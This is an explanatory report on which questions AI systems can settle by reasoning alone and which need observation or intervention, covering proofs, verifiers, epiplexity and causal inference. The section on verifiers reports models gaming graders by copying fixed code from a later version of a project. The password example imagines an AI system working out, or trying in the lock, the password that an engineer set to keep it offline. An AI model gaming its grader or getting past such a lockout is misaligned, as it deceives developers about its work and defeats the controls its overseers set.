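# Knowledge from reasoning and knowledge from real-world experiment in AI systems

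## What is the difference between learning by reasoning and learning by experiment?

People learn some things by reasoning and others by experiment. A mathematician can prove a theorem without measuring anything, but a doctor who wants to know whether a new drug lowers blood pressure has to give it to patients and take readings. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become very good at reasoning, so it now matters in practice how much of science they can do by reasoning alone. If a system could work out a drug's effect the way it works out a proof, the pace of new medicines would depend mainly on computing speed. If it cannot, the pace also depends on how long lab experiments and patient trials take.

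In this report, *reasoning alone* means drawing conclusions from what a system already holds (rules, axioms, training data, stored records) without any new measurement of the world. *Observation* means recording what happens without changing it, as an astronomer does. An *intervention* sets some part of the world to a chosen value and records what follows, as when a cook halves the salt and tastes the soup. An *experiment* is a planned physical intervention with a measured result. A computer run counts as an experiment only when the computer system itself is being studied, as when someone times a program. Computing a comet's path is therefore not an experiment on the comet.

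### Truths of thought and truths of experience

Philosophers say a person knows something *a priori* when the reason for believing it comes from thought, and *a posteriori* when the reason comes from experience. Moser (2011), in *A priori*, gives mathematical truths as the standard examples of a priori knowledge and truths of the natural sciences as the standard examples of a posteriori knowledge.

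In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume divided everything people can investigate into two kinds, relations of ideas and matters of fact. An example of a relation of ideas is that three times five equals half of thirty, which anyone can discover by thought alone, whatever the universe contains. Denying a matter of fact never involves a contradiction. "The sun will not rise tomorrow" makes sense, so no one can refute it by logic alone. Hume held that all knowledge of causes is knowledge of matters of fact. In his example, Adam has flawless powers of reason from the first moment but no experience of water, so he could not infer from its clearness and fluidity that it would drown him.

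Immanuel Kant replied to Hume that some judgments go beyond the concepts they start from and yet do not rest on experience. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge, A Priori* explains that Kant counted 7 + 5 = 12 among them because the idea of twelve is not contained in the ideas of seven and five. He thought the principle of cause and effect was another such judgment. But the example of Kant's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality* (2008) quotes still begins with the perception that a body lying in the sun grows warm. The mind contributes only the concept of cause, which turns this regularity into a law. Scholars still disagree about what Kant's answer to Hume was and whether it succeeds, but neither philosopher thought that anyone could learn by reasoning alone that sunlight warms stones.

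The difference lies in a person's reasons for believing something, not in how they learned the words. Nobody can grasp "red" without having seen something red, but anyone who has the concept can tell just by thinking that nothing is red all over and green all over at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* contrasts 2 + 2 = 4 with the similar-looking but false claim that two quarts of any liquid added to two quarts of any other make four quarts. Water and alcohol take up less room mixed than apart, and someone had to mix them to discover this.

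Other people's experience counts as experience too. Most people who know that water is H₂O have never tested it, but their justification still depends on chemists' experiments. According to the Stanford article, testimony passes evidence along and is not a primary source of it. A belief justified a priori is also not necessarily certain, and observation can overturn it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* describes a taxpayer who carefully adds up some figures mentally, then gets a different total from a calculator and rightly gives up the first answer.

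### Five situations

Hume's division is too coarse for someone who wants to answer a particular question, because "by thought" covers both a sum done in the head and a calculation that would occupy a supercomputer for a year. It helps to ask what a system would have to do to get the answer, given the information it already has.

Some questions can be answered by reasoning from stated rules. In a sudoku puzzle, the printed digits and the rules determine every empty square, so a patient solver needs no other information. Fermat's Last Theorem is an example from mathematics. The equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than two. A schoolchild can understand the statement, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years and sophisticated techniques to prove it. Reasoning alone can be slow and hard, both for people and for the AI systems that now prove theorems.

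In other cases people know the laws, but working out what follows from them is difficult. Hume insisted that only experience could teach anyone that one billiard ball sets another in motion. Physicists have since expressed what experience taught them as laws, so they can calculate where the balls come to rest after the opening shot of a game of pool, though the calculation is laborious and needs very exact starting positions. Similarly, Duraisamy (2025) points out in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* that the equations for the local behaviour of the atmosphere do not directly predict large-scale patterns such as El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific that upsets weather around the world. Hume also observed that geometry helps an engineer apply a law of motion to the parts of a machine, but that the law itself came from experience.

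An answer may also lie unnoticed in existing records. A householder who wonders when a pipe began to leak can check old water bills for the month when consumption jumped. After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers found that John Flamsteed had catalogued it as a star in 1690. The old position helped them calculate the planet's 84-year orbit without waiting for it to complete one. Duraisamy suggests that modern science holds more such answers than people can find, because there are far more possible combinations of data and hypotheses than a person can keep in mind.

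Some questions need a new observation. To find out whether it is raining outside, somebody has to look. Nobody could work out that the sun is about 93 million miles from the earth by analyzing the concept "sun". Astronomers had to measure the distance, though they did not have to move anything to do so.

Finally, some questions can only be answered by changing something and observing the result. A new tenant with an unlabelled fuse box has to flip switches to learn which one feeds the kitchen. Watching the box with every switch on would not show which one it is. Similarly, Michael Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction, the production of an electric current by a changing magnetic field, through experiment. As Duraisamy notes, he could not have deduced it from Maxwell's equations, which did not yet exist.

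An engineer today uses those equations to calculate the current from a generator. Answering this question once required an experiment, but calculation is now enough because people did the experiments and kept the results. Which of the five situations a question belongs to therefore depends on the knowledge available to whoever is answering it, and can differ between two people or between a person and a machine.

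### How a language model comes to know things

Most of the AI systems discussed here are *language models*, which developers train first to predict text and then, usually, to carry out tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build them. A model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called *weights*, determine what the model does. During *pre-training*, the model makes predictions about an enormous amount of material, and whenever a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

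Many developers disclose little about what goes into that material. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published all of the material for the comparatively small model described in *Olmo 3*. It comes to about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, computer code, academic papers and other sources. The team's collection of scientific documents includes 22.3 million that are longer than 8,000 tokens. Papers like these report melting points, trial results and the effects of mixing substances.

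For this reason a language model's reasoning always draws on experience. Its training text records centuries of other people's observations and experiments, and its conclusions about the physical world depend on them. Unlike Adam, it has read many accounts of drowning, so its grounds for saying that water drowns people are a posteriori, though second-hand. When a model answers a chemistry question without any new measurement, it is using reasoning alone in the sense defined above, but its answer may depend heavily on chemists' earlier experiments.

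The philosopher Timothy Williamson, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, imagines someone who has learned from long practice to judge distances by eye. With no ant in sight, this person pictures two marks nine inches apart and can tell that they would be farther apart than an ant's front and back legs. The person uses only imagination to make the judgment, but past experience trained that imagination. Williamson concludes that the difference between a priori and a posteriori knowledge has little significance. Defenders of the distinction reply that other methods, such as arithmetic, don't work this way, which seems right for proofs. But Williamson's description better fits a model's guesses about which reaction will work.

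After pre-training, developers refine the model, in part by *reinforcement learning*. The model tries something and receives a score, and an algorithm then changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect which answers people prefer or whether an answer is correct. Scoring for correctness suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

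The second kind of training has helped to produce models that reason at length before they answer. They write out intermediate steps, try possibilities and drop the bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once proposed a sugar cube. One that reasoned first considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, and correctly chose the last. The extra reasoning helped only because the model already knew the relevant facts about coffee.

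Test scores for Olmo 3 fit this pattern. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the version trained to reason at length scored 96.2 out of 100, while the team's previous model of the same size scored 49.2. On PopQA, which asks for facts about mostly obscure people and things, the newer model scored lower, 30.9 against 37.2. The models also differ in their training data, so reasoning length may not explain all of the difference in scores. But the results are roughly what one would expect if long reasoning helps most when the answer follows from the question, and cannot recover facts the model never learned, such as a person's birthplace.

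Developers can fill some of these gaps by connecting models to tools such as web browsers, memory, and computers that run programs. A model that looks up a birthplace in an online archive is still working from stored records, and a model that runs a long calculation is still reasoning from information it already has. A model that fetches the current reading from a weather station is making an observation, using an instrument that someone else operates.

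An AI system with a browser still cannot look up a fact that nobody has recorded. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, a profile of a company that builds laboratories for AI systems to run, argues that the most valuable facts in frontier science are missing from the text because nobody has done the experiments. The company's launch statement, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), adds that scientists seldom publish negative results, so the written record is biased as well as incomplete. The company has a commercial interest in calling intelligence "necessary, but not sufficient" for new knowledge, but Hume would have agreed.

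### A program and a flask

In reinforcement learning, a system practises by acting on an *environment*, which gives it a score called the *reward*. A *verifier* is a procedure that checks whether an answer is right. Chris Barber and Denain, who, for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people in the business of building environments, call it a grader.

Suppose the task is to fix a program that should sort names alphabetically. The environment is a folder of code that the AI system can edit and run. The verifier is a set of twenty tests, each of which gives the program a list and compares the output with the correct order. The reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

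Now suppose the task is to get more product out of a chemical reaction. The environment is a flask, a heater and some reagents, and the system chooses the temperature and the time. A chemist or a robot runs the reaction, then dries and weighs the product, and this measurement is the verifier. If the ingredients could have given at most 10 grams and the product weighs 6.2 grams, the yield is 62%, and the reward can be 0.62.

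The learning algorithm handles the tests and the reaction the same way, as a choice followed by a number. But the tests finish in seconds, while the reaction may take a day. The delay matters because the usual algorithms learn by comparing attempts at the same task, and learn nothing if every attempt fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 tries. At one reaction a day, 128 tries take more than four months.

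The test score also relies on knowledge someone already had, since whoever wrote the tests knew how to put names in order. Nobody needed to know the yield before it was measured. This is the attraction of what Periodic Labs calls a "physical reward function". eWeek's *AI Scientists Just Got $300M and a Robot Army* describes the company's plan, in which robots make and measure materials and the outcome itself supplies the reward.

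Either kind of verifier can give a high score to bad work. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about models that game the grader, for instance by finding the repaired code in a later version of the same project and copying it. A laboratory balance can also overstate how much product there is if the product is still damp with solvent.

Instead of running the reaction in a flask, the program can use a *simulator*, another program that computes how a modelled part of the world would respond to actions. Given a temperature and a time, it would solve equations for how fast the molecules combine and predict a yield in a fraction of a second. Simulators are tempting when experiments are slow and expensive. In protein crystallography, Duraisamy says, a single experiment can take months and cost thousands of dollars. But a simulator has biases of its own. If its equations leave out a side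 reaction, it will predict an excellent yield for conditions that would produce tar in the flask.

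## What can AI systems find out by reasoning alone?

A simulated chemical reaction can mislead because it is not the real reaction, but some mathematical problems can be settled by calculation alone. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that measured 855,597 units on a mathematical map. Anyone with the map could check the length by adding up the legs. Proving that no shorter trip existed took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one machine, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026). By June 2003 researchers had shown that every trip must measure at least 855,528 units, and in May 2004 they raised that lower bound to the length of Helsgaun's route.

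The map gave the distance between every two places, which was enough to determine the shortest trip, so nobody had to drive around Sweden during those months. The difficulty lay in ruling out the other routes. A closed bridge could still make the shortest route slow for a lorry driver, but finding that out would take information about the roads that the map doesn't contain.

Mathematics and the design of algorithms (step-by-step methods of computing) resemble the map problem. In both, the statement of the problem determines the answer, and a verifier can check an attempt without a real-world experiment. An AI system can therefore make millions of attempts and find out which ones worked as fast as its computers allow.

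### AlphaZero

Board games have the same advantage. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of a game such as chess or Go and had no records of human play. It played against itself, at first almost at random. A neural network estimated which moves were promising in each position and who was likely to win. A search used those estimates to look several moves ahead and usually found a better move than the network had suggested. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated until the program played better than any human.

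AlphaZero needed a simulator to play so many games, but its simulator was the game itself, since a knight's move in computer memory is a real knight's move. It therefore had no *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of performance that usually occurs when a robot that learned to walk in a simulator has to walk on an actual floor.

### The proofs of 2026

A proof, unlike a finished game, needs someone or something to check it. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture by finding arrangements in which the number of pairs grows faster than that. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that nine mathematicians checked the argument.

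Human checkers soon had more than they could read. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a single internal model, which it had given about 4,000 problems to try. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports an average of three hours of computing per solution found, and says most solutions came from one standard prompt. OpenAI later withdrew three of the manuscripts, all from a group that had no computer-checked proofs.

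The usual tool for computer checking is Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI model writes out every step of an argument. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, tests each step against basic logical axioms. Using the kernel to check an AI model's argument is not circular because, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, AI models are statistical, while the kernel applies fixed rules literally. Programmers have also written separate versions of the kernel in different languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others.

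Waves can pile up into a sharp peak, and the *local smoothing conjecture*, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, holds that such extreme focusing cannot last. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to the Ukrainian report *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (РБК-Україна, 2026), OpenAI's models generated a proof for every number of dimensions on 18 October 2026, and a version checked by the proof assistant Lean followed the next day.

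The proof also settled other famous problems. Quanta Magazine's *A Tower of Conjectures That Rests Upon a Needle* (2023) described a stack of conjectures in which each implies the one below. Local smoothing is at the top, Stein's restriction conjecture is in between, and the Kakeya conjecture is at the bottom. The Kakeya conjecture is about shapes that contain a needle pointing in every direction. Such shapes can have zero area, but according to the conjecture they are always large by another measure, the Hausdorff dimension. People proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The Kakeya and restriction conjectures are now both proved in all dimensions.

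Another result concerns multiplying square *matrices*, which are grids of numbers. The school method takes about n³ arithmetic operations for grids with n rows. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had lowered it to 2.371. The exponent cannot fall below 2, because the answer contains n² numbers, and many researchers expected 2 to be the limit. In October 2026 OpenAI showed that methods exist with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4, or 2.25. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* describes the company's follow-up on 24 November, a proof that no method can have an exponent below 9/4.

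The November result covers every possible method of multiplying matrices, including those nobody has thought of, so running programs could not have established it. The model reasoned by contradiction. It considered networks of simple operations that check whether a list contains any repeated item. A multiplication method with an exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to combine many such networks into one that is impossibly small, so no such method exists. The Russian article *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) gives the exact bound as at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, without counting additions. The Lean version covers methods that do not use division.

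Computer scientists had long assumed that certain other problems had no faster solution either. One is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, for which the best methods took roughly n² steps. Another is finding the shortest route between every pair of n junctions in a road network, which took roughly n³. They believed in these limits mainly because decades of effort had failed to beat them by much. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent saves about 1% of the steps, before any overheads, so the result will not make software run faster. But researchers had built many other results on the assumption that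 these exponents could not be lowered at all.

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof of the *exponential time hypothesis* the same month. The hypothesis held that for some problems computers can do little better than try nearly every possible answer. OpenAI also released a Lean version of its disproof. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis, told AFP that he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thought process (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

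### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function, now called the *zeta function*, that is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. He proposed that all the points where it equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Computers have since calculated trillions of these points and found every one on the line, but checking individual points cannot rule out an exception further out. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude tried to prove Riemann's proposal and failed, but it raised the share of the points that mathematicians could prove to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

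On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude over about six weeks. He suggested directions, and Claude developed the arguments and far outpaced him near the end. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) puts the proof at about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. One checking program took about 28 minutes to accept the whole proof and another took about three, according to a Japanese report, Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

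Lean can check that a proof proves its stated theorem, but somebody still has to check that the theorem is the intended one. Alpöge's files could have contained a subtly easier statement, or assumed the conclusion somewhere in the millions of lines. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, checked for both problems. The statement matched Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had written before the proof existed, during the project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. The proof used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The result extends to a generalised hypothesis about the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

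Few people can yet say why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge does not understand all of the arguments himself, and he described the code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He expects much of it to prove unnecessary. Mathematicians are now working on shorter explanations, which also requires no experiments.

### Right answers from theories that may be wrong

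*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physics that require long calculations, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, but physicists from neighbouring specialties would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under three dollars. Several of its answers had looked wrong until the team found mistakes in the human solutions.

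The model still got 46 without web access. Many of the problems rely on formulas from published papers, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have in effect memorised much of the literature. The model was calculating from a large body of physics that other people had worked out, whereas AlphaZero had only the rules of a game.

One of the problems is to calculate how often axions would turn into light inside a solid, given assumed values for the axion's mass and for how strongly it interacts with light. Axions are particles that some physicists have proposed but nobody has detected. A model can get this number exactly right even if axions don't exist. Someone has to build and run a detector to find out whether they do.

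The same is true of much grander results. In October OpenAI reported a proof that certain quantum theories exist in the mathematical sense, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. One of them describes the force that binds quarks into protons. Such a proof shows that the theory is mathematically consistent. Physicists' belief that quarks obey it rests on decades of measurements at particle accelerators.

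A consequence derived by reasoning can sometimes count against a theory. Earlier in 2026 an OpenAI model settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to calculate the flow of water and air. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* explains that the equations can predict infinite speeds. No real fluid moves infinitely fast, so the equations cannot describe every flow exactly. The model derived the prediction of infinite speeds by reasoning, but people know from experience that water does not behave that way. Engineers can still use the equations for pipes and wings, where measurements have confirmed them many times.

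Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. Such calculations normally come late in a physics project, after somebody has constructed a theory, decided what to ask of it and made the question calculable. Chandra and colleagues know of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics that AI agents have made on their own, and they suggest these earlier stages may be the reason.

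Checking is also weaker in physics than in mathematics. TheoPhysEval compares final numbers, and a faulty argument can produce a correct number by luck or through two errors that cancel. *PHYRD* (2026), another collection of physics problems, therefore tests derivations. In 63 of its problems a model must derive a published result, and in 43 it must work out what follows when the conditions change.

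### How can anyone learn something without new information?

All these results raise a puzzle. A theorem of information theory, the *data-processing inequality*, seems to imply that reasoning alone teaches nobody anything. Suppose that X is some fact about the world, Y is a record that bears on it, and Z is anything that a person or a machine computes from Y. The inequality is

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Here I(X;Y), the *mutual information*, measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

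Suppose a drug has an even chance of working, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty. A trial then gives a result that is 90% likely to be correct, whether or not the drug works. The result reduces the uncertainty by 0.53 bits, leaving about 0.47. If a language model has no other evidence about the drug, its conclusion can contain at most 0.53 bits of information about whether the drug works, however much analysis it writes.

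The proof takes two steps. Anyone who has Y can compute Z, so having both is no better than having Y alone. Having Z alone is no better than having both, so it is also no better than having Y alone. This limit holds however clever the computation is, so it applies even to a superhuman reasoner.

The same accounting gives strange results in mathematics and games. The axioms determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, so someone who knows the axioms has no uncertainty to remove, and a proof would supply zero bits. AlphaZero's skill supplies almost none either, because a short program containing the rules and the training method can reproduce it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that a theory on which AlphaZero learned next to nothing is "clearly missing the mark".

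Factoring a number shows where the mistake lies. The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Because it completely determines those primes, a person who has read the number has, according to the theory, no uncertainty left about its factors. In practice, almost nobody can name them on sight. A person who tries dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on finds the answer at the twenty-fourth prime: 8,633 = 89 × 97. They have learned the factors by calculation, without learning anything new about the world.

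The theory measures what an ideal reader, who sees every consequence at once, could learn from the data, but real readers have limited time. Factoring a 600-digit number by the same method of trial division would take the fastest computer ever built longer than the sun will last. Some codes rely on this difficulty. An ordinary eavesdropper may learn nothing from an intercepted message even if it contains everything an ideal reader would need to decipher it.

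The inequality sets an upper limit, and most reasoners start far below it. OpenAI's matrix paper is a recent example. Two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that one of its intermediate steps was a major discovery. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes it as a new minimum size for circuits that check a list for repeats, on a question open since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not mentioned the discovery, so although every reader of the paper already had the result, someone still had to recognize it.

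### Measuring what a limited reasoner can learn

Finzi and colleagues have tried to put a number on this kind of learning. They imagine an observer with a fixed budget of computing time who wants to describe some data as briefly as possible. The description has two parts. The first is a program P that predicts the data x and runs within the budget, and the second lists whatever the program failed to predict. The observer picks the program that makes the total as short as possible:

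length of P + log₂(1/P(x)),

where P(x) is the probability that the program gives to the data. The length of the winning program is the *epiplexity* of the data, a measure of the structure that this observer can learn from it. The remainder is *time-bounded entropy*, the part that looks random to this observer.

A thousand coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because the best program only assigns equal probability to heads and tails, and all thousand bits go into the remainder. A thousand repetitions of "01" also have almost none, because a tiny program predicts everything. Epiplexity is high for data in which a longer program shortens the remainder by more than the length it adds, such as pictures of animals or the code of a complicated algorithm.

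An observer's computing time can change which part something falls into. A *pseudorandom generator* is a short program that expands a secret number into a long string of digits. An observer with unlimited time could try every possible secret and reproduce the string exactly. To an observer with limited time, a good generator's output looks like coin tosses, so the program has in effect created randomness by calculation.

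Calculation can create structure in the same way. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off, and small patterns called gliders appear and travel across it. An observer with unlimited computing power would not need to know about gliders, because it could compute every square from the rules. An observer with less computing power can save effort by learning how gliders behave, and so gains knowledge that nobody wrote into the rules. The same explanation fits AlphaZero, whose network encodes a great deal of knowledge about good play that a player with unlimited time would not need.

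Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by plotting a neural network's prediction error as it trains and measuring the area between that curve and the final error. The area is small for random data, where the error never falls, and for trivial data, where it falls at once. It is large when the error falls gradually over a long period. They found that the measure tracks how well models perform on unfamiliar kinds of data, which may help explain why training on text carries over to other tasks more widely than training on images.

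Finzi and colleagues state two of the measure's limits. It depends on the observer, so the same file can be full of structure for one computer and noise for another. A high value also does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task.

Epiplexity also does not depend on whether the data are true. A model can learn a great deal about gliders even though nothing in nature has to move like one. A chemical simulator that leaves out a side reaction can also produce richly structured data, and a model trained on that data would learn detailed chemistry that does not match what happens in a real flask.

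## Which questions cannot be settled without observing or acting?

Reasoning is enough to find the factors of 8,633, but not to find a password someone chose at random. Suppose an engineer locks an AI system out of the internet with a password of ten random lower-case letters, then chats with the system for a week. All 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion) possible passwords fit the chat log equally well, so the system's first guess has about a 1 in 141 trillion chance of being right, whatever computer it runs on.

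People seldom pick letters at random, so the log may help. It shows which language the engineer speaks and perhaps a favourite football team, and leaked lists of old passwords show which words people like. A good reasoner could use these clues to improve its odds greatly. But suppose the system finds a note saying that the password is the name of the engineer's first cat. The best guess is now the most common cat name. The engineer's parents adopted the cat already named, so to do better, the system would have to work out what a stranger called a kitten twenty years ago. Hardly anything the engineer types today depends on that. The system could find the name in a minute by asking the parents, or by typing names into the lock, since each failed attempt rules one out.

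A system cannot determine a particular cat's name by reasoning alone when many possible worlds agree with everything it knows and differ only in that name. Better reasoning can work out how likely each world is, but not which one is real. The same is true of the amount of iron in a particular lump of ore, or the price people would pay for a product that nobody has yet offered for sale.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

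One look settles many particular facts, but a question about causes can stay open however long someone looks. Imagine a sealed machine with two lights, A and B. Light A is on half the time, and B matches A with probability 0.9. Someone who records the lights for years gets this table:

| | B on | B off |
|---|---|---|
| A on | 45% | 5% |
| A off | 5% | 45% |

The table is symmetrical, because A and B are each on half the time and each matches the other with probability 0.9. A could therefore control B through a slightly unreliable wire, or B could control A through one. The two machines would produce the same records however long they ran.

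If A controls B, forcing A on turns B on with probability 0.9. If B controls A, forcing A on has no effect on B, whose probability of being on stays at 0.5. A hidden timer that drives both lights, with occasional errors, would also fit the table. Forcing A on would again leave B at 0.5, so the experimenter would also have to force B and see whether A responds.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels. *Association* questions are about seeing, such as how likely light B is to be on if A is on. *Intervention* questions are about doing, such as how likely B is to be on if I switch A on. *Counterfactual* questions are about imagining, such as whether B would have been on if A had been, given that both lights were off just now. The first two probabilities are P(B | A) and P(B | do(A)), which are 0.9 and 0.5 in the machine where B controls A.

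*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the levels with an invented drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps them and harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients develop. In the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients survive and only 32% of untreated ones. But 25% would survive if everybody took the drug, and 40% would if nobody did. The drug looks beneficial in the records because about three quarters of the people who took it were resistant.

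A randomised trial would find that 25% of patients die without the drug and 40% die with it, but it would not show how many the drug saves. Those death rates fit a drug that saves nobody and kills 15% of patients, or one that saves 25% and kills 40%. No trial can decide between the two, because no patient can both take the drug and go without it. In the invented population every mechanism is known, so we can calculate that the drug would save 7.5% of patients and kill 22.5%. Of the patients who died untreated, only about 2% would have lived if they had taken it, so the doctors were choosing well.

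Bareinboim and colleagues prove the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which says that complete knowledge at one level almost never determines the answers at the next. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing. For every system of causes, the proof constructs another that would produce the same passive records but respond differently to an intervention. If any of the recorded quantities are related, a single hidden cause of everything, like the timer, can reproduce the records. If none are related, an added influence can leave the records unchanged. There are exceptions between doing and imagining, such as a light that copies another without error, but a randomly drawn system has probability zero of being an exception. More data of the same kind or more computing can't supply the missing answers.

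Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, measures how much is missing. One of his constructions is in effect a bigger version of the sealed machine, with a master light that goes on and off at random and two rows of, say, ten lights each. The first row copies the master. A second-row light is on exactly when the master and every first-row light wired to it are on. All the lights therefore go on and off together, and an observer's records give no information about which of the 100 possible wires between the rows exist. If every wiring is equally likely, even an observer with unlimited records has at most a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of identifying the right one. Ten interventions are enough to find it, each holding a different first-row light off and checking which second-row lights never come on.

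### What can take the place of an intervention

The theorem applies to passive data with no added assumptions. With the right assumptions, passive data can answer many causal questions. Suppose an analyst of the hospital records knows that doctors considered only blood pressure when they prescribed the drug. Then, among patients with the same blood pressure, the treated and the untreated are equally likely to be resistant, so comparing them is fair. Among patients with high blood pressure, all of the treated and 70% of the untreated survive. Among the rest, 1.6% of the treated and 31% of the untreated survive. About 24% of all patients have high blood pressure. Weighting the two blood pressure groups by size gives 25% survival with the drug and 40% without, exactly the rates a trial would have produced.

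The calculation is easy, but whether it gives the right answer depends on the assumption about the doctors. If they had also gone by how ill a patient looked, and nobody had written that down, the calculation could give a wrong answer, and nobody could detect the mistake from the records.

If light A always changes before light B, then B does not control A, though a timer might still drive both. The shape of a relationship can also reveal its direction. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a known result that passive data can identify the causes when every effect is linear and the random variation does not follow a bell curve. Emadi shows that knowing which variables directly affect which closes nearly the whole gap between observing and acting, provided there are no hidden common causes and every combination of values sometimes occurs. With hidden common causes,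 a large gap can remain even when these direct effects are known.

Researchers sometimes justify such assumptions with background or expert knowledge, according to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021). Much of that knowledge comes from earlier interventions. An AI system that has read the medical literature may know how doctors prescribe, and could then work out the result of a trial nobody has run.

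Sometimes events outside a researcher's control can serve as an experiment. In London in the early 1850s, two companies piped water to houses in the same streets. Only one had moved its intake up the Thames, away from the city's sewage. The physician John Snow compared their customers and found far more cholera deaths in the houses with the dirtier water. Neighbours were alike in most other respects, so the difference was strong evidence that the water was spreading the disease. An AI system with the same records could have drawn the same conclusion, but only because one company had moved its intake.

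### How many interventions?

When no assumption or accident can settle which variables cause which, experiments are needed. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) calculates how many it takes to find out which of N variables directly cause which. If each experiment sets one variable, the worst case takes N − 1 experiments. If an experiment can set any number of variables at once, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough. For 1,024 variables, that is 1,023 experiments in the first case and 11 in the second.

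Setting a variable here means randomising it, as if by tossing a coin, so that nothing else in the system affects its value. If an experiment randomises A and leaves B alone, any direct link that still shows up must run from A to B. If it randomises both, the experimenter learns nothing about the pair. So each pair needs an experiment that randomises exactly one of the two. One way to arrange this is to give each of the 1,024 variables its own ten-digit binary number. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so ten experiments cover all the pairs. In an eleventh round, the experimenter records the variables without setting any, which shows which pairs are directly linked.

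A laboratory that could set only 16 of the 1,024 variables at a time would need 191 experiments. All these counts assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases get into the data. They also assume that each experiment yields enough data to show every statistical relationship clearly, so one experiment might require thousands of measurements.

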